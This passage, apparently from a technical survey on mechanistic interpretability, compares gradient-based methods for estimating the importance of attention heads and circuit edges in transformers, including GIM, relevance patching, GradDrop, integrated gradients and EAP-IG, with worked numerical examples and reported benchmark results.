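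The size of GIM's lead differs between the two metrics because they treat the signs of edge scores differently. CPR uses signed scores and is higher for circuits that leave out components harmful to the right answer. A circuit without those components can have a larger logit difference than the full model, so CPR can exceed 1. CMD ranks edges by absolute score and counts any departure from the full model as an error. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be particularly good at telling helpful edges from harmful ones.

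The results are very different for single heads. Zhang and Wang compared GIM with plain attribution patching on 13 combinations of model and task, using the average error on the five heads with the largest measured effects. GIM was significantly worse on 12 of them. Four examples show both the error and the share of the true top five that each method found:

| Model and task | Plain error | GIM error | Plain top five found | GIM top five found |
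|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1% | 54.7% | 88% | 75% |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.1% | 41.4% | 70% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5% | 25.7% | 87% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 71.4% | 46% | 24% |

The greater-than task in GPT-2 Small was the one exception on error, and even there GIM found slightly fewer of the right heads.

Zhang and Wang attribute the conflict to the different aims of the two tests. They measure the reference effect by patching one head while the others keep working. If a second head or token can compensate, the correct score for the first is close to zero, and GIM's adjustment for joint removal makes the estimate worse. The circuit benchmark removes everything outside the circuit at once, so a component can matter a lot when its backup is also removed.

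The benchmark results are evidence for this explanation. Exact edge patching measures isolated effects with no linear approximation, yet on the name task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B it had a CPR of 1.21 against GIM's 2.02, and on multiple-choice questions 0.85 against 2.47. Perfect estimates of isolated effects would therefore not have produced better circuits than GIM by this measure.

The halving probably contributes to the errors for single heads too. If an early head's output affects the metric only through a later head's values, and the attention weights stay fixed, the plain estimate is exact and GIM's is half the correct size. A head in the last layer has no later attention product, so its gradient isn't halved in this way. GIM can therefore change how heads are ranked for reasons unrelated to joint removal.

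A smaller experiment by Zhang and Wang on Pythia-410M suggests the opposite. Across all the model's attention heads, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%, and their own version of Kramár and colleagues' method reduced it to 2.9%. The errors could still have grown on the few heads that matter most. Zhang and Wang also describe the second method's cancellation step differently from Kramár and colleagues, so the 2.9% figure is weaker evidence about the published correction.

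Edin and colleagues say that the right score depends on the causal question. GIM assumes that a change always affects all the interacting attention scores, an assumption they call naive. Plain attribution patching is the better starting point for predicting the effect of patching one head. GIM looks more useful for choosing many components to keep or remove together.

### Relevance patching

A related method replaces the gradient with a set of propagation rules. In relevance patching, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the attribution patching formula but substitute a coefficient ρ for the gradient:

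score = (h′ − h) · ρ

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its parts. Its rules are designed to make the shares of each layer's inputs add up to the share of its output. In a transformer, they hold the attention weights and the normalisation scale constant, and halve the gradient at gated products. The method takes no more passes than attribution patching.

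Another rule covers smooth activation functions such as GELU, which multiplies its input x by Φ(x), a factor that rises from 0 to 1. The rule treats Φ(x) as fixed. At x = 2, GELU's output is 1.95, so setting x to zero lowers the output by 1.95. The ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 2.17, while the rule predicts the drop exactly. For any other replacement value, the rule is an approximation. If a contrast prompt gives x = −1, the output falls by 2.11, while the rule predicts 2.93 and the gradient 3.26.

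Holding the attention weights constant avoids the saturated softmax by leaving it out. Queries and keys then score zero, as does any part of a head's effect that comes from changing later attention weights. In the two-head example, relevance patching would score the early head at 0, even further from the measured −2.63 than the plain estimate of −0.06. Edin and colleagues argue that an earlier method with the same rule discards potentially crucial information.

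The measured agreement is nevertheless good on the name task. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the scores with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs and eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. Relevance patching correlated better with activation patching than attribution patching did, and the improvement was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 with relevance patching, compared with 0.006 with attribution patching.

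Those gains are much less relevant to attention heads, whose first-order estimates have less error to remove. The comparison also covers only one task, so it doesn't show how much the missing attention routes matter on other tasks.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026), the most recent broad comparison, classes GIM and relevance patching as gradient methods with hand-made changes to the backward pass. It tests GIM and AttnLRP, another set of propagation rules for transformers, alongside plain gradients, integrated gradients and exact patching. The paper's own method did significantly better than every baseline tested, for both whole components and edges.

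That method learns the ranking. At each training step it picks a circuit size at random, partly replaces the lower-ranked components with their values from a contrast prompt, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. The gradient at the first step is the attribution patching formula, but evaluated in a model where every component is already partly replaced. The method can therefore detect components whose backups are weakened, which a single gradient in the intact model cannot do. It requires a training run for each task, and it produces a ranking for choosing circuits but does not estimate the effect of patching one head.

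Arora and colleagues also criticise CPR, the metric on which GIM had its clear lead. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor performance at others. Circuits that contain at least a fifth of the components account for 80% of the area, so the metric mostly reflects large circuits. A random ranking scores about 0.25, mainly because the largest circuits include nearly everything. GIM's average of 2.13 is therefore good evidence that it ranks components usefully across large circuits, but weaker evidence that it finds the few most important heads.

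## Cancellation between examples, tokens and paths

A head's score sums contributions from many examples, every token position and every route through the later layers. Large positive and negative contributions can cancel in any of these sums. A score near zero is correct if the effects measured by ablation or patching cancel too, but if only the estimates cancel, the score misses an effect that those methods would detect.

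### Between examples

If a head's gate gradient is +0.3 on one example and −0.3 on another, the signed average is 0 but the average absolute value is 0.3. Michel and colleagues call the absolute value crucial for this reason.

The absolute score can rank heads wrongly because it doesn't estimate the average change in loss. Head A below is the one just described. Removing head B greatly increases the loss on the first example, but the loss is nearly flat at the starting point, so the gradient misses most of the increase.

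| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured changes in loss on the two examples | −0.3, +0.3 | +0.5, −0.1 |
| First-order estimates | −0.3, +0.3 | +0.11, −0.10 |
| Average measured change | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average signed estimate | 0 | 0.005 |
| Average absolute estimate | 0.3 | 0.105 |

The signed average is accurate for A but almost completely misses B. The absolute average detects B but ranks it below A, even though removing A leaves the average loss unchanged. The absolute average is safer for someone who will check the top heads by patching, because checking A wastes only one set of runs. The choice is less clear for pruning. Pruning by the absolute average would delete B before A, which raises the average loss, but Molchanov and colleagues' exhaustive measurements suggest that heads with large effects of either sign are risky to remove.

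Choi and colleagues prove only that the rise in average loss is at most the sum of the removed heads' absolute scores plus a term for curvature. This bound can be very loose. For head A, the score adds 0.3 to the bound, but the actual change is zero. They argue that the curvature term is usually smaller than the score term, but in the two-head example the curvature term is 0.5 and the score is 0.036. The bound for removing head 1 is therefore 0.536, about five times the measured rise of 0.109, and nearly all of it comes from curvature, which the score leaves out.

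Attribution patching has the same mismatch. Kramár and colleagues want the size of a component's average effect but estimate it by the average size of its effects, because imprecise estimates of opposite sign could otherwise cancel by mistake. To see how often measured effects cancel, they use a cancellation ratio:

1 − |sum of the effects| / sum of the absolute effects

The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. It is 1 for head A and 0.33 for head B. On the name task, Kramár and colleagues found that effects often cancelled across prompt pairs, but they did not measure how many important components a signed estimate would have missed.

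Averaging absolute values still understates a head that matters on only a few prompts. Kramár and colleagues saw some components that responded to only one name. Each of their six names is the right answer in 20 of the 120 prompt pairs, so a component with an effect of 0.6 on one name and none on the others averages 0.1, with or without absolute values. Saving the estimate for each example avoids choosing a summary in advance, and takes only 288,000 numbers for BERT-base and 2,000 examples.

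### Gates shared by a batch

Some released software also uses the batch version of the score, which takes the absolute value only once per batch. One example is *run bertology*, a script partly adapted from Michel and colleagues' code and released by Hugging Face, which maintains a popular open-source library of transformer models. The script creates one gate per head for the whole batch and adds the absolute value of each batch's gate gradient to a running score. *run prune gpt*, a version for GPT models, does the same.

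The ranking can then change with the batch size. Suppose head C's gate gradient is +0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability on each example, while head D's is always +0.1. If the loss is an average over the batch, the expected scores are:

| Batch size | Head C | Head D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 0.082 | 0.100 |
| 32 | 0.042 | 0.100 |

C scores three times as high as D with one example per batch, but less than half as high with 32. The order changes because D's gradient always has the same sign, which can happen when the calibration data differ from the training data. At a trained optimum, where every head's average gradient is zero, larger batches would mostly preserve the ranking.

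The script's default batch size is 1, which should give the original formula. However, a user pointed out in the forum post *BERTology compute_heads_importance without zero grad* that the script doesn't reset the gate gradients between batches. PyTorch, the software it runs on, adds each new gradient to the previous total unless the code resets it. The absolute value is then taken of the sum of all the gradients so far, so examples cancel even at a batch size of 1.

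This can reverse a ranking. Over 2,000 examples, head C's running total fluctuates around zero, with an average size of about 7. A head with a gate gradient of +0.01 on every example has a running total that grows steadily, with an average size of 10. It would rank above C, although its correct score is one-thirtieth of C's. Resetting the gradients after each batch, as the user suggests, fixes the problem.

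An older version of Hugging Face's library accepted one row of gates per example and used that row in every layer. Hugging Face's *updating head masking, readme and docstrings* replaced this with one row per layer, shared by all examples. The same update documents an option to save the heads' outputs and their gradients. One dot product per example then gives the correct gate gradients at any batch size. If the loss is averaged over the batch, each dot product must be multiplied by the batch size.

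A batch size of 1 still leaves some cancellation in language models, because one text contains many predictions. The GPT script uses the loss for the whole text, so a head that helps predict one word but hurts the prediction of another can score near zero. Saving the head outputs doesn't separate these predictions, since the gradient at each position combines the losses of all later predictions that depend on it. Separating them takes one backward pass per prediction. Interpretability researchers usually avoid the problem by studying a single predicted token.

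### Between token positions

Even with a single prediction, the gate gradient adds up one dot product for each position where the head writes.

Suppose we estimate that removing a head's output at one token would change the loss by +0.50, at a second token by −0.45 and at a third by −0.03. The head's total score is the sum, 0.02. If the estimates are accurate and the effects are additive, this is the right score for someone who plans to delete the head, because deletion removes all three outputs at once. But it would mislead someone who wants to know where the head matters, because it hides the large effects at the first two tokens.

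The small total could also be wrong. If the measured effect at the first token is +0.80 and the other two estimates are exact, deleting the head raises the loss by 0.32, which is 16 times the estimate. Comparing the absolute value of the total with the sum of the absolute values, here 0.02 and 0.98, shows which heads are prone to this error. The comparison needs no extra passes because the dot products for each position are already available.

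However, the sum of the sizes is a poor replacement for the score, because it doesn't estimate the effect of any single intervention and it tends to grow with the length of the text. A head whose effect has size 0.001 at each of 1,000 positions gets a sum of 1, even if half the effects are positive and half are negative.

Splitting a head's score by position makes sense because one can patch a head at a single token. Kramár and colleagues score each position separately, so their scores can't cancel between positions. Splitting the dot product at one position into the entries of the head's output is less useful, because the terms would depend on an arbitrary rotation, as weight-by-weight scores do.

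Eryılmaz and Akturk use a coarser split to prune vision transformers that divide an image into windows. They estimate each head's importance within each window, so they can remove a head from some windows and keep it in others. This suits a model that can skip a head for part of its input, but deciding whether to delete a head everywhere still requires its total importance.

Cancellation between positions might also explain why some heads that attended to decisive words scored low and were pruned from Choi and colleagues' models. Their own explanation is that the score uses a head's output but does not directly use its attention pattern. Scores for separate positions would help to tell the two explanations apart, but they do not report them.

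### Direct and indirect effects

A head's output can reach the final logits in two ways. It can stay in the residual stream until the end, or it can change what later heads and MLP layers write. The direct effect of a patch is the change in the metric when all later components keep their original outputs. The indirect effect is everything else, so

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

The two often have opposite signs when later components compensate for the patched one, which is a form of self-repair. Suppose patching a head has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90. The total is 0.10, and activation patching correctly reports it as small. But the first-order estimate has to get a small difference between two large numbers right. Assume that the direct part is exact and only the indirect part has an error:

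| Error in the size of the indirect effect | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 11% too small | −0.801 | 0.199 |
| None | −0.900 | 0.100 |
| 5% too large | −0.945 | 0.055 |
| 11% too large | −0.999 | 0.001 |
| 22% too large | −1.098 | −0.098 |

Overestimating the indirect effect by 11% makes the estimated total 100 times too small, because the indirect effect is nine times as large as the total and any percentage error in it becomes nine times as large in the total. The estimate is this close to zero only when the error is close to 11%. At 22%, the estimate has the wrong sign but almost the right size, so the head would still stand out in a ranking by absolute value.

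### GradDrop

Kramár and colleagues' correction, GradDrop, breaks up such coincidences by leaving out one layer's contribution at a time. For a model with L layers, it works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and run the backward pass with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. The gradient still flows through the rest of the residual stream.
2. Score every component with this modified gradient, using the usual attribution patching formula.
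3. Repeat for every layer and average the absolute values of the L scores.
4. Multiply the average by L/(L − 1).

Blocking a layer is equivalent to holding its output at its original value. A component's score is always zero when its own layer is blocked, because none of its output gets through. The factor in step 4 makes up for that zero, so a component with only a direct effect keeps its original score.

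Take the head with the 11% error in a model with 12 layers, and suppose that one later layer carries the whole indirect effect.

| Blocked layer | Score |
|---|---|
| The head's own layer | 0 |
| The layer that carries the indirect effect | 1.00 |
| Each of the other ten | 0.001 |

The average absolute score is 1.010/12, and multiplying by 12/11 gives 0.092. This is far above the plain estimate of 0.001, but it is close to the true effect of 0.10 only by luck. The same head would score 0.022 in a 48-layer model. In the 12-layer model, it would score 0.182, nearly twice its true effect, if the indirect part had no error. GradDrop therefore makes a hidden head visible in a ranking but does not reliably estimate its effect.

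GradDrop can also lower a score. If a head acts only through one later layer, blocking that layer gives a score of zero, and in a 12-layer model the head keeps 10/11 of its plain score. Kramár and colleagues show that the reduction stays small as long as few later layers matter to a component. They also think GradDrop is unlikely to make a score more than about three times too large, because that would require a lot of cancellation between paths.

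Blocking whole layers can't separate opposing effects that pass through the same layer. If two heads in the same later layer carry indirect effects of +1.00 and −0.999, blocking that layer removes both, and none of the modified scores is large.

### Cost and results

For a model with L layers, GradDrop adds L backward passes to attribution patching. Reusing intermediate results reduces this to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2, because the gradients in the layers above the blocked one don't change. For GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, that is 6.5 backward passes, or about 13 forward passes. Scoring all the heads on one prompt pair then takes the equivalent of about 17 forward passes, up from 4. Exact patching takes 144, one for each head, so GradDrop saves much less computation than the plain estimate does when there are few components to score.

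Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia-12B with the city prompts. It helped less than the softmax correction for attention components, but it greatly improved the ranks of the most important MLP neurons that attribution patching had missed. Across their experiments, it either reduced the number of missed components or left it unchanged. But it looked worse than the softmax correction alone in their overall comparison of computation, because that comparison counts its fixed number of extra passes even when there is nothing more to find.

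As evidence that cancellation had caused the misses, they divided the absolute value of the direct effect by that of the total effect. This ratio is 10 for the head in the worked example. For the three neurons that GradDrop improved most, it was 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median was 0.77 among components with any direct effect. Among all components it was 0, because most are at earlier token positions and have no direct connection to the output.

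The first two neurons fit the explanation well. A direct effect 5.35 times the total requires an opposing indirect effect at least 4.35 times the total. The third has no direct effect, so we can't tell from its ratio whether indirect paths cancelled each other. Three neurons picked for their large improvement are also weak evidence about how often cancellation hides attention heads.

### Why several prompts help

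The coincidence depends on the exact size of the error, which varies between prompts. Suppose the estimate for the worked example is 0.001 on one prompt pair and correct on nine others. The average is 0.090, close enough to the true 0.10 for most purposes. Kramár and colleagues likewise found that averaging over many prompt pairs reduced the benefit of GradDrop. They recommend GradDrop for single prompt pairs, only the softmax correction for attention components on many pairs, and the plain estimate for neurons.

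The average must use absolute values. If the indirect effect is estimated exactly on half the prompts and overestimated by 22% on the other half, the resulting estimates are 0.100 and −0.098 respectively. Their signed average is 0.001, which is as inaccurate as the original estimate, while their average absolute value is 0.099. Averaging doesn't help if the error is the same on every prompt. For example, a uniform 11% overestimate gives 0.001 regardless of the number of prompts.

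Scoring edges also reveals opposing paths. In the worked example, the edge from the head to the output would score 1.00 and the edges to later components would add up to −0.999, so the head would stand out even though its total is close to zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore leave GradDrop out of their recommended method for edges, where it would also multiply the number of dot products.

Direct effects are easy to compute for every component, so someone interested only in them doesn't need any of these corrections. But direct effects are zero for all heads at earlier token positions, and they miss any head that works only by influencing later heads.

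## Integrated gradients over attention weights

A gradient taken in the intact model can miss an important head if the response is flat at that point. Averaging the gradient over several points between the replacement value and the actual value makes this less likely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced this method as integrated gradients and used it to score a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) applied it to the attention weights inside BERT and ranked heads by the resulting scores.

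### Scaling a layer's attention

Let A = [A₁, …, A_H] be the attention matrices of all the heads in one layer. Let F(αA) be the probability that the model gives to the correct label when α multiplies every attention weight in that layer. Earlier layers stay the same and later ones respond as usual. The attribution matrix of head h is

Attr_h(A) = A_h ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A_h dα

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Hao and colleagues approximate the integral with m = 20 steps:

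Attr_h(A) ≈ (A_h/m) ⊙ Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F((k/m)A)/∂A_h

In practice, one scales the layer's attention to 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%, runs the model forward and backward each time, averages the gradients, and multiplies them by the original weights. The head's importance is the largest entry of its matrix, averaged over examples:

I_h = Eₓ[max(Attr_h(A))]

Each layer needs its own path, so scoring BERT-base takes 12 layers × 20 steps = 240 forward and 240 backward passes per text. Ablating its 144 heads one at a time takes only 144 forward passes, so for ranking heads, ablation measures their exact effects with less computation. The gradients are more useful for scoring single attention weights, because BERT-base has about 2.4 million of them for a 128-token text, far too many to remove one by one.

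### The link to gate gradients

The sum of a head's attribution matrix is closely related to its gate gradient. Let gᵢ be the gradient of F at the head's output hᵢ. Raising Aᵢⱼ slightly adds a little more of W_O vⱼ to hᵢ, so

∂F/∂Aᵢⱼ = gᵢ · W_O vⱼ

Multiplying by the weight and summing over the matrix gives

Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ∂F/∂Aᵢⱼ = Σᵢ gᵢ · (W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ) = Σᵢ gᵢ · hᵢ = ∂F/∂ξ_h

With α = 1, this equals the gate gradient of the same target because a head's output is linear in its attention weights. The derivative treats those weights as independent variables, so the head's own softmax doesn't affect it.

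Multiplying a head's attention weights by α has the same effect as setting its gate to α. The sum of the entries in the head's attribution matrix therefore equals the gradient with respect to its gate, averaged as all the gates in the layer increase together from 0 to 1. Hao and colleagues' score differs from Michel and colleagues' in that it averages the gradient along this path, targets a probability instead of the loss, and uses the largest entry of the matrix instead of the sum.

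### One gate or the whole layer

In the two-head example, the result depends on which gates move. For the loss, the estimated effects of removal are:

| Gradient | Head 1 | Head 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the intact model only | 0.0360 | 0.0360 | 0.0719 |
| Averaged along each head's own gate | 0.1088 | 0.1088 | 0.2176 |
| Averaged along both gates together | 0.3375 | 0.3375 | 0.6750 |

The second row matches the measured effect of removing each head alone because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating a derivative from 0 to 1 gives the difference between the function's values at 0 and 1. The third row takes the effect of removing both heads and divides it between them, and neither head has an effect of 0.3375 when removed alone.

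Sundararajan and colleagues call the property behind the third row completeness. As α grows, the chain rule gives the rate of change of F(αA) as the sum, over all heads and entries, of weight times gradient. Integrating both sides gives

Σₕ Σᵢⱼ Attr_h(A)ᵢⱼ = F(A) − F(0)

The right-hand side is the effect of removing every head in the layer. Removing the two toy heads separately raises the loss by a total of 0.2176, while removing both together raises it by 0.6750. The difference of 0.4574 comes from their interaction. Completeness requires the method to assign this difference to the heads, and here each head gets half.

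The shares don't always accurately reflect the effect of removing a single head. If the heads contribute 3 and 1 to the margin instead of 2 each, the joint path gives them 0.5062 and 0.1687, a ratio of three to one. Removing them separately raises the loss by 0.2951 and 0.0304, a ratio of almost ten to one. The gate gradients also have a ratio of three to one. Both heads act through the same margin, so on any one example the joint path multiplies their gate gradients by the same factor and preserves their order. The order can change when heads act through different nonlinear steps, or when that factor varies between examples.

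The joint path is more useful for heads that back each other up. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate a flat response with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Let x = ξ₁ + ξ₂, the sum of two heads' gates, so either head alone gives the full value. With both heads fully on, the gate gradients are zero, and removing one head has no measured effect. The joint path gives each head 0.5, because both gradients are 1 until the gates are half open. But it only detects backups within the same layer, since heads in other layers stay fully on.

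Other paths divide the same total differently. Closing gate 1 and then gate 2 gives the original toy heads scores of 0.1088 and 0.5662, and closing them in the opposite order swaps the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only single path that always gives interchangeable inputs equal scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such uniqueness results fix the class of methods and the path in advance. These results don't determine whether an engineer should scale one head or a whole layer, because that depends on what the engineer plans to remove.

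The discrete sum adds a smaller error. It includes the gradient at the intact model but not at the fully closed layer, where the toy loss is steepest, so 20 steps give 0.3138 for each head instead of 0.3375. Taking the gradients at the midpoints of the 20 intervals would give 0.3373 with the same amount of computation.

### Attention that no longer sums to 1

At α = 0.5, every row of the scaled attention matrix sums to 0.5, which a softmax never produces. The integration path therefore passes through attention matrices that the model never saw in training, and at α = 0 the whole layer is zero-ablated. The scores therefore share the weaknesses of other scores that use zero as the replacement value.

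*On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) uses the same integral, also with 20 steps, to test whether BERT relies on attention from a candidate answer to the related word in the question. They say this simulates pruning a particular head, but their formula scales all the heads in the layer, so it divides the effect of removing the layer among those heads.

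Leaving the rows unnormalised has the advantage that lowering one attention weight doesn't raise the others. In Edin and colleagues' example of attention self-repair, the gradients at the attention scores are zero, but integrated gradients over the attention weights gives each of the two interchangeable tokens an attribution of 0.5 if the metric is the head's output. However, a token that receives almost no attention gets an attribution close to zero, even if a small change in the query would make the head attend to it.

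Starting from uniform attention instead of zero would keep every row's sum at 1 along the path, since a mixture of two sets of weights that each sum to 1 also sums to 1. The integral would then measure the effect of where the heads attend, so a head whose values were the same at every token would score zero. This differs from the effect of pruning, which removes a head's entire output.

### A probability and a maximum

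Changing the target from the loss to the probability changes which examples count. The loss is −ln F, so

∂F/∂ξ = −F × ∂L/∂ξ

The gradient of the correct label's probability is small when that probability is low, even if the loss is very steep. In the two-head example with 1.8% exceptions, the loss gradient is −0.0360 on an ordinary example and +1.9640 on an exception. The probability gradients are +0.0353 and −0.0353, respectively. Exceptions account for half of the average absolute loss gradient but only 1.8% of the average absolute probability gradient. The signed average gradient is zero for the loss and 0.0341 for the probability.

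Taking the largest entry of the attribution matrix has a bigger effect, as these made-up heads show:

| Entries of the attribution matrix | Sum | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|
| Head A: 100 entries of 0.004 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| Head B: one entry of 0.05, the rest zero | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Head C: 0.30 and −0.29, the rest zero | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Head D: one entry of −0.20, the rest zero | −0.20 | 0 |

Scoring each head by its largest entry prevents cancellation between tokens, so head C stands out. But it ranks head A below head B, although A contributes eight times as much in total. It also gives head D a score of zero, even though D works against the correct label and an absolute gate gradient would rank it second. Completeness no longer helps interpret the scores, because the largest entries don't add up to the effect of removing anything.

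### Pruning results

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on four classification tasks, scored the heads on 200 held-out examples, and removed the lowest-scoring heads first. They compared their score with two rankings from Michel and colleagues, the Taylor score and the change in accuracy when a single head is removed. Their score did much better than the accuracy ranking and about as well as the Taylor score. The clearest difference they report from the Taylor score is on MNLI with 10% of the heads left, where accuracy was about 60% with their score and 40% with the Taylor score, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three labels.

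On 200 examples, accuracy moves in steps of half a percentage point, and removing one head usually changes few answers, so many heads must have tied or differed only by chance. Measuring the change in loss or probability would have separated them better, so the poor result for the accuracy ranking isn't evidence against exact measurement in general.

In another test, Hao and colleagues removed heads from every layer at once. Removing the two highest-scoring heads in each layer caused an extreme drop in accuracy, while keeping them gave nearly 97%, higher than the intact model's accuracy on any label in the four tasks (at most 92.79%). The accuracy is probably this high because they ranked the heads separately for each test example using its correct label, which isn't available when the model is in use. They also compared their score with each head's average attention weight. Taken literally,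 that baseline can't rank heads, because each row of weights sums to 1, so every head has the same average on a given text.

Head scores were strongly correlated across the three tasks that compare two sentences, but different heads were important for the sentiment task. Hao and colleagues also used the highest-scoring attention weights to find words that mislead the model. Inserting "with" and "math" into the second sentence of MNLI examples cut accuracy on one label from 82.87% to 0.80%. This result is better evidence for the scores of single attention weights than for the ranking of heads.

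### Paths between two prompts

In circuit discovery, the path usually runs between a contrast prompt and the clean prompt. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, added such a path to edge attribution patching and called the result EAP-IG. They mix the two prompts' token embeddings in steps and run the whole model on each mixture. With x for the clean embeddings and x′ for the contrast embeddings, the score of an edge from node u to node v is

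(contrast output of u − clean output of u) · (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

where ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss at v's input. They use m = 5, so the method takes about five times as long as plain edge attribution patching. With m = 1 the two are identical. Because most of the gradients come from mixed prompts, the method also works with KL divergence, whose gradient on the clean prompt is zero. It still needs a contrast prompt aligned with the clean one, as *Beyond Patching* points out.

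Completeness doesn't carry over to these edge scores, because u's output need not move in a straight line when the embeddings do. Suppose an input goes from 0 to 1, u outputs its square, and the metric is the square of u's output. The metric changes by 1, but multiplying the total change in u's output by the average gradient gives only 2/3, because u's output is small for too much of the path. Moving u's output in a straight line gives exactly 1, but requires separate runs for each layer. Hanna and colleagues tested a version of this slower method and found that it worked about as well as theirs.

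A circuit's faithfulness is 1 if it performs as well as the full model after contrast activations replace everything outside it, and 0 if it does no better than the full model on the contrast prompt. On GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from plain edge attribution patching on all six tasks. The gap was about 0.1 on the greater-than task and at least 0.2 on the task of giving a capital's country. On subject-verb agreement, the plain method's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because they lacked the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer. On the name task, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits found with exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

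EAP-IG found better circuits than the plain scores did, but its estimates were not consistently better. Its scores had a higher correlation with exact patching, above 0.8 on every task, but similar absolute errors and significantly worse Kendall correlations over all edges. EAP-IG agreed better with exact patching only on roughly the top 50 edges. Hanna and colleagues suggest that its accuracy on those edges explains the better circuits.

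They also found that averaging the gradients on the clean and contrast prompts, which requires no path, is a strong competitor. EAP-IG beat it on only one of the six tasks. In the two-head example, averaging the slopes at the two ends of gate 1 gives 0.1372, which is 26% above the correct value of 0.1088 but much closer than the plain estimate of 0.0360.

These experiments also weaken the case for judging a method by its overlap with known circuits. The smallest plain circuit that contained 90% of the heads and other nodes in the hand-built name circuit had a faithfulness of zero.

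### Steering around flat regions

A straight path can still cross flat regions. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, followed one edge on the name task and found gradients near zero on the first and last fifths of its path. Their method chooses each point on the path using the model itself. Starting from the clean activation γ₀, it repeatedly takes a step that brings the model's output closer to its output with the contrast activation:

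γⱼ₊₁ = γⱼ − gⱼ/‖gⱼ‖

where gⱼ is the gradient of the squared distance between the two outputs. The edge score is the total change in activation times the average loss gradient at these points.

With 97.5% of the edges removed from GPT-2 Small, the results were:

| Method | Names, faithfulness | Greater-than, faithfulness | Time for names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain edge attribution patching | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
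| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

The large gain on names isn't evidence that the scores are closer to the effects of patching. A flat stretch is part of the true response, and leaving it out makes the average gradient too high. For example, if an attention weight's score falls from 6 to −6, the weight falls by 0.995. If every sampled point had a score between −1 and 1, where the sigmoid is steepest, the estimated fall would be at least 2.36, which is impossible for an attention weight. A true path integral would avoid this error by multiplying each gradient by the step taken at that point, but EAP-GP multiplies the plain average gradient by the total change.

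The update doesn't guarantee that the path reaches the contrast activation either. Each step has length 1, so five steps may stop short of a distant target or overshoot a near one. Zhang and colleagues found that more than five steps sometimes made circuits worse, and suggest that the path oscillates near its end. A path that doubles back also loses the guarantee that, when only one input changes the output, that input gets a non-zero score. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that completeness ensures this for paths that never reverse direction in any input, but not for paths in general.

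### Variation between prompts

Even exact effects vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every edge of GPT-2 Small exactly and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For plain edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the two are equal, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean, which is still enough to change which edges near the cut-off are included in a circuit.

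Méloux and colleagues did not repeat this measurement for EAP-IG, but they tested how stable its circuits were. They resampled the prompts 100 times, with replacement, and built a new circuit from each sample. Averaged over three models and three tasks, two circuits shared 56% of the edges that appeared in either, below the 80% that they tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. If the two circuits are the same size, 56% means that about 72% of each circuit's edges also appear in the other. The measure counts all edges equally, however, so the strongest edges may be more stable than the circuit as a whole.

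Changing the method can affect the circuit more than changing the prompts. On the name task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues found a circuit of six edges when they used EAP-IG and took the median score across prompts. Summing the scores instead gave seven edges, only two of which were in the first circuit. Averaging the clean and contrast gradients, with summed scores, gave nine edges, only one of which was in the first circuit. But all three circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts, so their disagreement shows how fragile very small circuits are, not that the model has several equally good ones.

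## Correcting the estimate with curvature or exact measurements

Zhang and Wang compute how the gradient changes at the starting point, rather than averaging gradients along a path, and add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, ½δᵀHδ. The only error left is the remainder Φ(δ). In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a few components exactly and use the errors they find to adjust the other estimates. This is their main method, Guided-AP, and it doesn't use curvature.

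### One Hessian-vector product

The Hessian of even one head is large. In GPT-2 Small, a head's output before the projection has 64 entries per position, so a 15-token prompt gives 960 entries and a Hessian of 921,600. The correction needs only the product Hδ, which takes one extra backward pass:

1. Run the model forward and backward to get the gradient g, and keep the record of the computation so that g can itself be differentiated.
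2. Compute the single number g · δ and differentiate it with respect to the activation, holding δ fixed. The result is Hδ.
3. Add half of δ · Hδ to the first-order estimate.

In the two-head example, this gives 0.0713, about two thirds of the measured 0.1088.

### Several steps or a midpoint

When the patch is too long for one expansion, Zhang and Wang split it into K equal steps:

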